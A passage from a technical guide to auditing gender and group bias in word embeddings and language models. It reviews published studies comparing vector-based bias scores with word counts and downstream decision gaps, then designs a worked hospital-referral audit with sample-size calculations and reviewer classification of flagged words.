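Most of these comparisons used word2vec or GloVe. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan reported a broad gender pattern in 12 models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Qwen3 Embedding and Nomic Embed v2. They scored about 103,000 English words and phrases on a gender direction built from five pairs, such as he/she and man/woman. They compared these scores with people's ratings of each term on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

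Abstract terms leaned male in every model, with an average correlation of −0.174 between male lean and concreteness. Concreteness averaged 3.42 in the most female tenth of terms and 2.83 in the most male tenth. Among words for acts of communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and leaned female, while "justify" and "condone" were abstract and leaned male. Verbs and adverbs also leaned more male than nouns for physical things.

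The pattern is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.174 accounts for about 3% of the variation, and the average for single words was −0.085. Controlling for word frequency barely changed the association for single words. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the component words accounted for about half of the association.

Images provide independent evidence that the pattern is real. Guilbeault and Desikan collected more than 11 million pictures from Google searches for the same single words and used a vision model to classify the faces. Searches for more abstract words returned a higher share of male faces, with a correlation of −0.22 between concreteness and male share. However, that figure counts a search with no faces as 0% male, and concrete words return fewer faces. Among searches that returned at least one face, the correlation was −0.07. The researchers also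 found the pattern in the words that people and language models freely associate with a cue, but this is weaker support because they used the same 12 models to score the gender of the responses.

The study measured gender in text with vectors, not counts, so it doesn't show that abstract words are more frequent in text about men. An auditor shouldn't infer this from their male lean in a current model. To judge a word like "justify", it is better to compare its gender score with those of other abstract verbs than with zero.

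### Diagnosing a disagreement

Before using the table, an auditor should check that the vectors and the counts come from the same text and use the same gendered words. Several of the causes can apply at once.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The vector leans much more strongly than the counts, in the same direction ("nurse") | Shared context words such as "midwife" amplify the lean | List the context words that contribute most, then measure direct co-occurrence with gendered words only |
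| The vector is near zero but the counts are clearly uneven ("ballpark") | Training error, or a pattern of use that the gendered words don't capture | Put an interval on the counts; if it excludes equal use, believe the counts |
| The vector and the counts lean in opposite directions ("architect") | Noise around a small lean, or counts that treat the frequency of "he" and "she" differently | Recount with and without an adjustment for the frequency of the gendered words |
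| Many common words lean male in the vectors but not in the counts | The frequency artefact | Compare each word with others of similar frequency, or retrain on shuffled text |
| A group's WEAT score varies between places or periods along with how often its names occur | The frequency of the names | Report the name frequency and control for it |
| The vector leans but the counts are zero or tiny | Sparse counts, or a lean borrowed from similar words | Add synonyms and more text; treat the vector score as a hypothesis until then |
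| Abstract words lean male in the vectors but occur evenly | The general association between men and abstract words | Compare with words of similar concreteness and the same part of speech |
| Two vector scores disagree about the same text | The embedding method or the scoring formula | Inspect the separate cosines, and repeat with a second embedding and an averaged score |
| The vectors and the counts agree with each other but not with job statistics ("librarian") | The text describes different people from the workforce | Read and label a sample of sentences; do not adjust the measure to fit the statistics |

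## Testing whether a missed difference changes what a system does

Vector scores and word counts describe what goes into a system, not whether it treats people differently. To test that, an auditor has to run the system on its downstream task, such as referring patients or ranking applicants, and compare the results for each group. A word like "flomax" can reveal a patient's sex without doing harm, because the program that reads the notes may give it no weight. A word can also contribute to a biased decision even if its vector looks neutral and it appears equally often in text about each group.

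### The gap in true-positive rates

The usual comparison looks at the people who should get a positive result. Suppose a hospital's program reads notes and suggests which patients to refer to a specialist, and that 100 women and 100 men in the test really need a referral. The program picks out 60 of the women and 75 of the men. Its true-positive rate, also called recall, is 60% for women and 75% for men, so the gap is −15 percentage points. In symbols, for a group $g$ and a correct answer $y$,

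$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\, Y = y), \qquad \text{Gap}_y = \text{TPR}_{\text{women},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the program's answer, $Y$ is the correct one and $G$ is the person's group. With only 100 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −28 to −2 points, so a test of this size barely establishes that there is a gap.

This measure counts only missed cases, so a program could bring it to zero by referring everybody. An auditor should also compare specificity (the share of patients without the need whom the program doesn't refer) or precision (the share of referred patients who have the need). The auditor should also check the answers treated as correct. If they are doctors' past referrals, and those doctors referred too few women, a program that copies the doctors perfectly will also refer too few women but have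 no gap.

### Three ways to test a suspect word

Comparing a system's errors by group requires only test cases labeled with the correct answer and the group. It can detect a gap that the people who wrote the word lists didn't anticipate, but it doesn't identify which words caused the gap.

To test particular words, the auditor leaves the trained program as it is, changes the words in the test notes and counts how many answers change. The auditor can swap "she" and "he", but has to delete "Flomax" because it has no counterpart. If deleting it changes the answer for 8% of the men and hardly any of the women, the program relies on the word. If no answers change, the program may still rely on it, because notes that mention "Flomax" may also mention "prostate", and either word may be enough to produce the same answer.

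Retraining shows whether the program can use other words in place of the suspect ones. The auditor deletes the suspect words from the training text as well, retrains the program and compares the errors again. For example, the original program might give "flomax" a large weight and "prostate" none, because the two words occur in the same notes and one is enough. Deleting "flomax" from the test notes would remove the gap in errors, but after retraining, the program would give the weight to "prostate" and the gap would return. The intensive-care study suggests this can happen, because models that trained for longer recovered patients' sex from notes without pronouns.

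### Predicting occupations without "he" and "she"

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used all three tests on programs that predict people's occupations. They collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, and the program has to predict it from the rest. One kind of program recorded only which words were present, another averaged the words' embeddings, and a third was a neural network that processed the embeddings in order.

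The program that recorded which words were present recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, and they made up 11.6% of those whom the program correctly identified:

$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

If a recruiter used this program to find surgeons, it would worsen an existing imbalance. A second round of screening with the same error rates would reduce women's share to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, with all three programs, the gap was generally less favourable to women in occupations with fewer women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86.

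Next, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender markers, so that "she" became "he" and "Mr" became "Ms". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-presence program, 4.6% with the neural network and 12.2% with averaged embeddings. The swap corrected some errors. Of the female rappers whom the word-presence program classified correctly only after the swap, 14.7% had originally been classified as models. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this test doesn't show what the program would predict if the person were a man, because a man's biography might also differ in other words.

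To see what those other words contribute, the team deleted first names, pronouns and titles from all the biographies and retrained the programs. The gaps shrank, and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. But large gaps remained for some occupations, and the correlation between the gaps and women's share of each occupation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a separate classifier predicted the subject's gender from the edited biographies with 68.2% accuracy.

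The words that contributed most to that classifier's predictions were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network also gave "women" more weight when trained without pronouns than with them, so the word seems to have served as a substitute for them. However, three of these five words name a gender, and a longer deletion list would have removed them. The remaining gaps are therefore an upper estimate of what subtler proxies contributed.

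When De-Arteaga and colleagues put "she" back into the test biographies, the network trained without the word gave it more weight than the network trained with it. They attribute this to the embeddings, which let a network apply what it has learned about one word to others with similar vectors. Deleting a word from the training text therefore doesn't stop a network from reacting to that word later.

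### How debiasing can widen the gap

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, repeated the occupation test with debiased GloVe vectors. They compared ordinary vectors, text with the gendered words deleted, hard debiasing, and what they call strong debiasing. Hard debiasing leaves "he" and "she" on opposite sides of the gender direction, while strong debiasing removes that direction from every word, including those two, and gives both members of each gendered pair the same vector.

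| Version | Accuracy on occupations | Average size of the gap | Accuracy of a gender classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the average gap by 31% according to the paper's figures, although its text gives the increase as 20%. The last column comes from a classifier used to predict gender from the network's internal summary of each biography.

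Prost and colleagues attribute the result to noise removal. About 95% of the words in a biography are on the neutral list, and their small, irregular projections on the gender direction obscure the clearer signal from words like "he" and "she". Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' projections to zero and keeps the signal.

Hard debiasing could make a person's gender easier to detect. Suppose a hypothetical biography has two gendered words, each with a projection of 0.3 towards the subject's gender, and 98 neutral words whose projections vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gendered words add up to 0.6, and the neutral words add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.99. A program that uses only the sign of the total will identify the subject's gender correctly about 73% of the time. Hard debiasing removes the neutral words' projections, and with them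 the noise, so the program is then always right.

The real network could already pick out individual words, so it had less to gain. The gender classifier's accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%, which seems a small change to explain a much larger gap. The paper gives no margins of error, and another training run might produce a smaller increase. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment doesn't fully establish it.

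Prost and colleagues also tested the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Removing the gender direction from every word gave a gap of 0.103, which is worse than no debiasing. "He" and "she" differ in more than one dimension, so the program could still distinguish them after this step. Making the pairs identical gave a gap of 0.080 when used alone. The two steps together reduced the gap about as much as deleting the gendered words did, with less loss of accuracy. They did not eliminate the gap, and the gender classifier still did better than chance.

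### Stereotypes in sentences without gendered words

*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tested the effect of indirect associations more directly, using coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. An existing test, WinoBias, uses sentences with "he" and "she" and compares performance when the pronoun fits the stereotype for an occupation with performance when it doesn't. Dawkins wrote sentences without gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful," where "they" refers to the nurse. In the paired sentence, the nurse likes the doctor, and "they" refers to the doctor. A biased system will do better on the first sentence, because people associate both nursing and beauty with women.

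After hard debiasing, the female-stereotyped adjectives in the test had no average association with words like "she" and "he". They were still closer to occupations such as "nurse" than to occupations such as "doctor", by an average cosine difference of 0.047, down from 0.064. The next table gives the performance gaps in percentage points. The RAN method pushes apart neutral words that a shared gender lean has brought together. The last column uses training text that Dawkins augmented by gender swapping.

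| Vectors | Sentences with "he" or "she" | Sentences without gendered words | Without gendered words, after training on swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe, gender number dropped | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Hard debiasing removed about three-quarters of the gap on sentences with pronouns but less than a fifth of the gap on sentences without gendered words. INLP, which stops linear classifiers from recovering gender, widened the gap on those sentences. Swapping gendered words in the training text helped in most cases but nearly doubled the gap for hard-debiased vectors, so an auditor can't assume that adding a second correction will reduce the gap further.

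With ordinary GloVe, the system chose the correct one of two occupations 55.5% of the time, little better than guessing. A more accurate system might rely less on stereotypes. The tested system also used a second set of vectors, computed from context, which Dawkins left unchanged. Even so, the experiment shows that associations a projection score misses can affect what a program does.

### Clinical predictions before and after debiasing

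Medical predictions gave a similarly disappointing result. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model further on the MIMIC-III notes and used its vectors for 57 prediction tasks. One was predicting death in hospital. The other 56 were 28 diagnosis tasks, each run once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. They then trained a second version with adversarial debiasing, in which an additional network tries to guess the patient's gender from the vectors while the main model learns to make it fail.

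| Tasks with a significant gap between women and men | Original vectors | Debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 of 57 | 9 of 57 |
| Specificity | 20 of 57 | 20 of 57 |
| Share of patients given a positive prediction | 25 of 57 | 25 of 57 |

The researchers put most weight on recall because a missed diagnosis is usually worse than a false alarm. Of the 13 recall gaps before debiasing, eight favoured men. Chance alone would produce about three significant gaps in 57 tests, so most of the 13 are probably real. The decline to nine after debiasing is weaker evidence of improvement, since a gap that narrows slightly can lose statistical significance and still do harm. A new classifier could still recover gender from the debiased vectors.

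The original vectors also produced recall gaps for other groups. Recall for Hispanic patients differed significantly from recall for another ethnic group in seven tasks, and was lower in all seven. Recall for Black patients differed significantly in five tasks, and was lower in four. Recall differed significantly between Medicare patients and others in 33 tasks.

A gap between men and women in the row for positive predictions may reflect a real difference in disease rates. If a disease is more common in men, an accurate model should predict it more often for men. Adversarial debiasing pushes a model towards equal rates of prediction, which the researchers consider a questionable aim in medicine. They took the correct diagnoses from billing codes, so any bias in those codes would affect every comparison in the table.

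In *Hurtful Words*, the model also linked hypertension with male words after training on the notes. But men were 55.8% of the patients whose discharge notes mentioned hypertension, almost exactly their share of all patients in the database, so a difference in word use doesn't seem to explain the link.

### Do vector scores predict what a system will do?

Running a full test for every embedding takes a lot of work, so developers would like a vector score that predicts the result. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked whether WEAT scores could predict it. They trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish, using word2vec and fastText vectors, to resolve coreference and to detect hate speech in tweets. To get a wide range of WEAT scores, they made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, either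 by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding.

The relationship between WEAT and the performance gaps was not consistent across tasks, languages and types of vector. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the coreference gap with word2vec, but none with fastText. For hate speech, some of the correlations were negative. The kind of embedding could also reverse the direction of bias. Before any modification, fastText gave hate speech precision that was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women, while word2vec gave precision that was 4 points lower for tweets about men.

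Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing or GN-GloVe, but they expected both to change WEAT scores without changing what the system did, because words keep many of the same neighbours after debiasing. Prost and colleagues had already found that hard debiasing made a system more biased.

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two measures were about different stereotypes. WEAT's standard lists include words for mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test is about occupations such as doctor and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the coreference test's data. The rank correlation between WEAT and the coreference gap rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with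 the new words.

This is a serious correction to the earlier conclusion, but only for coreference. For hate speech detection, the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 for both gender and race, even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends quite directly on which occupation is closer to "he" or "she", whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. A referral program that reads whole notes is probably more like hate speech detection than coreference.

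A high correlation also doesn't mean that a WEAT score of zero is safe. In the same experiments, embeddings that scored zero still produced a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F-score. WEAT can rank embeddings from more to less biased and still put the neutral point in the wrong place. Katô and Miyao advise against replacing the coreference test with WEAT.

In language models too, the correlation between an internal measure of bias and behaviour can depend on computing both on the same dataset. One internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with several measures of behaviour when the datasets matched. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the internal measure on a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

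Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight widely used models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest social class. Each model first distributed 100 points among possible status levels for a surname. It then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' records were identical except for the name.

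Gemini gave upper-class surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet the surname made almost no difference to its decisions. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decisions across the models was 0.20, but with only eight models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.59 to 0.79. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.07.

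The near-zero effects are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the decisions varied little and so left little for the associations to predict. The effects show that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions when the records contain better information. The study measured associations from the models' answers, not their vectors, so it bears only indirectly on WEAT. One model also rated applicants lower when their records showed any surname than when they showed no name, which a comparison of upper-class and common surnames alone would have missed.

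### Bias without gender-associated words

Word counts that show little gender association can also be misleading. Belem and colleagues chose 500 words that had nearly the same pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "he" and "she" in the Pile, and had ChatGPT use them in short sentences that would make sense about anyone. They discarded sentences that contained a more strongly gendered word, then compared the probabilities that 28 language models gave to the "he" and "she" versions of each remaining sentence. They counted a model as fair on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other.

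The models were fair on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. For "We appreciate that he's here" and its female counterpart, 22 of the 28 models assigned a higher probability to the male version. Stricter limits on gendered words made almost no difference, changing the models' scores on the shortest sentences by at most 1.33 percentage points, so the remaining word associations were evidently not the main cause of the unfairness.

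The frequency of the pronouns may explain some of this. In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues counted, "he" is more than three times as common as "she", so words with equal PMI for both pronouns still occur near "he" more often. A model that reproduced this imbalance exactly would assign a higher probability to the "he" version of every such sentence and fail the test each time. But several models, including OLMo-7B and the largest Pythia model, favored the "she" version in most of the sentences where the two probabilities clearly differed, which the frequency of "he" can't explain. Belem and colleagues looked for other patterns in the sentences and found no obvious ones.

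The models were also choosing between pronouns, not making decisions about people, so these results don't establish that the models would treat women and men differently in hiring or medicine. But the results do show that word counts aren't enough to conclude that a model is unbiased, so an auditor who finds no unevenly used words still has to compare the system's errors by group.

### Removing directions inside current models

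The strongest evidence for geometric methods comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed directions from the internal vectors of language models and reduced bias in their hiring decisions. The method resembles the 2016 subtraction, but it changes vectors that the model computes as it processes an application. If a model infers an applicant's gender from the name of a sports team or a college, that inference may lie along the same direction as the word "she". Editing a fixed table of word vectors can't remove such an inference. The test was also the right one because it measured the models' decisions, not only the positions of their vectors.

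Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another, as a study of images shows. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested methods that correct a model's vectors after training. They used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a program has to distinguish two classes of vehicle. Each class usually appears with a particular background and a particular extra object, so the program can learn to rely on either cue. The pictures are hardest when both cues point to the wrong class.

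The team computed vectors with CLIP and classified the pictures in two ways. They either trained a linear classifier on the corrected vectors or chose the class whose text description had the highest cosine with the picture. The table gives accuracy on the hardest pictures:

| Method | Trained classifier | Cosine with a description |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| RoboShot | 8.1% | 0.0% |
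| FairerCLIP | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| PRISM | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| SEM | – | 61.3% |
| The team's own method | 81.2% | 81.2% |

All four existing methods in that column did much worse than no correction when used with a trained classifier. (SEM changes only the vectors of the descriptions, so it can't affect a classifier trained on the pictures.) With the cosine rule, FairerCLIP and SEM helped a lot. So the same correction can help one system and harm another that uses the same vectors, and an auditor has to test it in the system that will use it.

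RoboShot and both versions of PRISM use a language model to identify the misleading cues, and it may identify the wrong ones. Mertia and colleagues therefore gave PRISM the correct cues. PRISM's accuracy with a trained classifier rose from 3.2% to 17.7%, still less than half the accuracy without debiasing. The directions for the two cues had a cosine of 0.58, and the researchers think that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. They also suggest that removing several directions destroys information about the vehicles.

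Their own method is also geometric, but it doesn't require anyone to name a cue. It looks for pairs of pictures from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. Of these pairs, 94.8% shared a background or an additional object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear transformation that pushes such pairs apart and keeps pictures of the same class together.

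Having two cues at once seems to explain much of the damage on UrbanCars, but damage also occurred with single cues. PRISM raised a trained classifier's accuracy for the worst-affected group from 70.4% to 81.7% on pictures of actions, but lowered it from 73.7% to 64.8% on pictures of birds.

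## Designing an audit that uses both vectors and text

The same correction can help one system and harm another, so an audit should start from a particular system and the decision it makes. Suppose a hospital uses a program that reads the records of patients with chest pain and suggests whom to refer to a cardiologist. The hospital has applied hard debiasing to the program's word vectors and wants to know whether the words in the records still lead the program to treat women and men differently.

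### State the decision and the claim

"The embedding is unbiased" is too vague to test. The auditor should write down claims that a result could contradict, and keep claims about vectors, text and decisions apart. For this hospital they might be:

- With gendered pairs that the debiasing did not use, the words lean no further than comparable control words.
- No word on the list is much more common in the records of one sex.
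- Among patients who need a referral, the program picks out women and men at the same rate.

The first claim can be true while the other two are false. Separating the claims stops anyone from using a good vector score as evidence of fair referrals. If nobody can say what result would refute a claim, the auditor should rewrite it before collecting data.

### Fix the choices in advance

An auditor who sees the results first can choose a word list or threshold that makes them look better or worse. The hospital should therefore record its word lists and thresholds in a dated file before it sees any results.

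The hospital groups patients by the sex in their records, and staff check 200 records by hand for errors. The report also gives the number of patients the two categories leave out.

For the text part of the audit, the hospital merges each patient's notes into one record so that each patient counts once. It then randomly divides the patients into a development set, used to choose words and thresholds, and a held-out set of 4,000 women and 4,000 men. Dividing by note instead would put text copied between a patient's notes in both sets, which a search for long identical passages would reveal.

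Word use can also shift when a hospital changes its forms. *Change-point analysis of textual data* (Milošević and Perovic, 2026) gives a test for such shifts. The test compares the word counts up to each month with the counts expected if frequencies had stayed constant, and takes the largest standardised difference. It detected several changes in 68,542 abstracts of machine-learning papers from 2007 to 2025. If it detects a change in the hospital's records, the auditor should analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

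The auditor draws 1,000 words at random from those that occur in at least 1% of the development records, in order to estimate how often the vectors miss a difference across all such words. Checking a list of suspicious words would find more problems per hour but wouldn't provide that estimate. Clinicians can add words if the report lists the results for those words separately.

The text test flags a word if the difference in its use is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and its odds ratio is at least 1.5 in either direction. The vector test flags a word if its lean exceeds that of 95% of control words, which are words of similar frequency used evenly across groups in the development records. This cut-off is relative because typical cosines vary from one embedding to another, though a fixed one would be simpler.

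### How many records?

Suppose that a word appears in a share $p_1$ of one group's records and $p_2$ of the other's. The number of records needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{test}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\text{test}}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. A rise from 1% to 2% then requires about 2,300 records per group. Testing 1,000 words raises the requirement:

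| Correction | Threshold for the p-value | Records per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 2,300 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if about 150 words pass | 0.0075 | 3,600 |
| Dividing the threshold by 1,000 | 0.00005 | 7,100 |

With 4,000 records per group and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the hospital would detect a rise from 1% to 2% about 84% of the time. It would detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% only about a quarter of the time, so the audit will miss many modest differences.

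These figures assume independent records. If the hospital counted notes instead of patients, it would have to multiply the figures by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of notes per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between notes on the same patient. With ten notes per patient and a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 8,600 notes instead of 2,300 records.

### Score the original and the debiased vectors

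The original vectors show how strongly the words were associated with one gender before debiasing. To score the debiased vectors, the auditor needs word pairs that the debiasing did not use, such as sister/brother and aunt/uncle. Du and colleagues found that singular pairs gave more repeatable scores than plural ones. They also compared three scoring rules and found that the rules had low consistency with each other for most words, so the auditor should choose one rule in advance and report a second as a check.

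Each score needs an interval. If the hospital trained the vectors itself, it can resample patients with replacement, retrain from a new random start, draw a new sample of pairs and score the words again. The middle 95% of 200 such scores gives an interval that reflects variation from the patients, the random start and the pairs. The computing time is manageable. Valentini and colleagues trained word2vec on 1.7 billion words at about two hours per pass on a four-core desktop computer. At that speed, 200 runs of five passes over 50 million words would take about two and a half days.

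Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, offer a faster method for GloVe, called GloVe-V. If the context vectors stay fixed, finding a word's vector is a weighted regression with one observation for each context word. The usual regression formula then gives the uncertainty of word $i$:

$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2 \left( \sum_j f(X_{ij})\, v_j v_j^{\top} \right)^{-1}$$

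Here $X_{ij}$ is the co-occurrence count, $f$ is GloVe's weight for that count, $v_j$ is the context vector and $\sigma_i^2$ measures how badly the vector reproduces the counts. A word with few contexts has a small sum and therefore a large uncertainty. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, Vallebueno and colleagues could not establish whether "surgeon" or "dentist" was closer to "doctor" (p = 0.10). The WEAT effect for career and family words was reliably larger than the one for mathematics and arts (p < 0.001), but not reliably larger than the one for science and arts (p = 0.11).

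GloVe-V requires the co-occurrence table, and it works only for words with more distinct context words than the vector has dimensions. In a *New York Times* corpus, 36% of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% did with 50-dimensional vectors. GloVe-V also treats the corpus as fixed, so a word that is very common in a few records can have a narrow interval even though its score may change a good deal when the auditor resamples patients. Resampling suits the hospital's claim better because the claim concerns future patients.

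As a final check on the vectors, the auditor can retrain them on shuffled text, as Valentini and colleagues did with Wikipedia, to find any leans that come from word frequency.

### The Bayesian critique of single scores

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that WEAT's averages hide the variation among individual cosines and create false confidence. They simulated two lists of eight words and two lists of eight attributes, drawing every cosine from the same normal distribution so that the data had no built-in bias. One sample still had an effect size of 1.27, out of a maximum of 2, although the underlying cosines differed very little. For one attribute list, the 95% interval for the difference between the two word lists ran from 0.005 to 0.061, and for the other it included zero.

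Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report that about 38% of 10,000 such simulations produced an effect size at least as extreme, but by the published formula the share should be about 1%. WEAT's shuffling test is also valid in this simulation, because the sixteen words are independent. The false-alarm rate is therefore the weakest part of their critique. The critique's stronger points are that a standardised effect can look large when the differences in cosine are tiny, and that WEAT has no control words.

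Their alternative method models every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) separately. Each group word, such as "she" or "muslim", has four average distances: to its own group's stereotypes, to other groups' stereotypes, to neutral words about people and to unrelated words. The model assumes that, for each of these four kinds, the averages for different group words vary around a common value. This pulls the estimates for poorly measured words towards those for the rest. For each average, the model gives a range that has an 89% probability of containing it.

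In vectors trained on Reddit, gendered words were at a distance of about 0.6 from the stereotypes of both genders and about 0.9 from the control words. The model provided no good evidence that gendered words were closer to their own gender's stereotypes than to the other gender's. Debiasing mostly moved both sets of stereotypes together, which a single average would have hidden.

The hospital can use the control words and the word-by-word ranges without adopting the whole model. The ranges may still be too narrow, because the model has no term for an attribute word that is unusually close to every group word. Checking whether two ranges overlap is a crude comparison, so it is better to calculate a range for the difference itself.

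### Measure use in the held-out records

For each word, the auditor counts the women and men whose records contain it and computes an odds ratio with a confidence interval. If repetition within a record matters, the auditor can compare occurrences per million words, but the standard tests for such rates assume that each word is drawn independently.

Mildenberger (2023) explains in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* why that assumption produces false positives. Words cluster in a few documents, so adding or removing one document changes a word's rate more than the tests allow for. The remedy is to shuffle the group labels among whole documents many times, recompute the difference each time and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. The auditor needs at least 19,999 shuffles for a p-value to reach 0.00005, the strictest threshold when testing 1,000 words. In simulations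 by Milošević and Perovic, resampling whole documents also gave more reliable tests than assuming independent words when documents differed from one another.

Mildenberger's test assumes that the two groups' documents are of similar length and type. If women's records are longer, they will contain more of almost every word, so most of the 1,000 words would lean towards women. The auditor could then compare records of similar length. As another check, the auditor could split the women at random into two halves and run the whole analysis on them, which should flag almost nothing.

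Correcting for multiple tests can noticeably change the results. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) tested 97 words for changes in meaning. Forty showed significant changes at first, and 30 still did after a correction for false discoveries.

### Cross-tabulate the results

The invented audit gives these results for the original vectors:

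| | Use differs | No difference found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors flag the word | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Vectors pass the word | 110 | 790 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 words that the vectors pass, 110 differ in use, or 12% (95% interval 10% to 14%). Of the 150 words that differ in use, the vectors catch 40, or 27% (95% interval 20% to 34%). The auditor can calculate these intervals because the words were drawn at random, but the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, since related words tend to occur in the same records.

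The vector test is informative, since 40% of the words it flags differ in use, compared with 12% of those it passes. But its 83% overall agreement with the counts is misleading, because a test that flagged nothing would agree with them on 85% of the words.

Both measures make errors. The vector threshold would flag about 43 of the 850 evenly used words even if they leaned no more than the control words, so most of the 60 vector-only flags are unsurprising. If the correction works as intended, seven or eight of the 150 differences in use may be false. Some of the 790 words that neither measure flags are not neutral, because the audit would often miss a small difference. To call a word evenly used, the auditor should require its whole interval to lie within a range chosen in advance, such as odds ratios from 0.67 to 1.5. Even with identical counts in the two groups, this takes about 47 mentions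 per group, or 4,700 records per group for a word that appears in 1% of records.

The auditor then repeats the vector row for the debiased embedding. Every neutralised word passes the test on the original gender direction, so the test detects none of those that differ in use. It may still detect some with the new pairs. The total of 150 stays the same.

### Have clinicians sort the disagreements

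Cardiologists, nurses and someone who knows the hospital's forms review the 170 words that only one measure flagged. For each word, they read a sample of sentences from each group's records without knowing which measure flagged it. Two people classify each word independently, and poor agreement means the categories need clearer definitions. The reviewers also check the direction of the difference for the 40 words that both measures flagged.

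| Word | Women's records (of 4,000) | Men's records (of 4,000) | Vector flag | Reviewers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husband | 720 | 60 | Yes, male | Gendered by definition |
| maternal | 200 | 200 | Yes, female | Gendered by definition |
| hypothyroidism | 320 | 80 | No | Warranted difference |
| anxious | 480 | 240 | No | Possible proxy |
| questionnaire | 400 | 200 | No | Artefact of the count |
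| plan | 3,600 | 3,590 | Yes, male | Artefact of the vectors |

"Husband" is in the cell for agreement, even though its vector leans male and its use leans female. "Plan" has the same male lean after shuffling, so its frequency explains the flag. "Questionnaire" comes from a printed form used mostly in a women's clinic. The referral program removes the form before it reads the record, so the word can't affect a referral.

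The reviewers consider the difference for "hypothyroidism" warranted because the disease is more common in women and a cardiologist needs to know about it. The program could still use the word to infer a patient's sex, so "warranted" means only that the word belongs in the record. The reviewers should write down a medical reason each time they use this category, because a hospital that put every uncomfortable result in it would learn nothing from the audit.

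"Anxious" takes more work. The reviewers first check whether diagnosed anxiety explains the gap:

| | Women's records with "anxious" | Men's records with "anxious" |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety diagnosis | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| No anxiety diagnosis | 280 of 3,500 (8%) | 140 of 3,750 (3.7%) |

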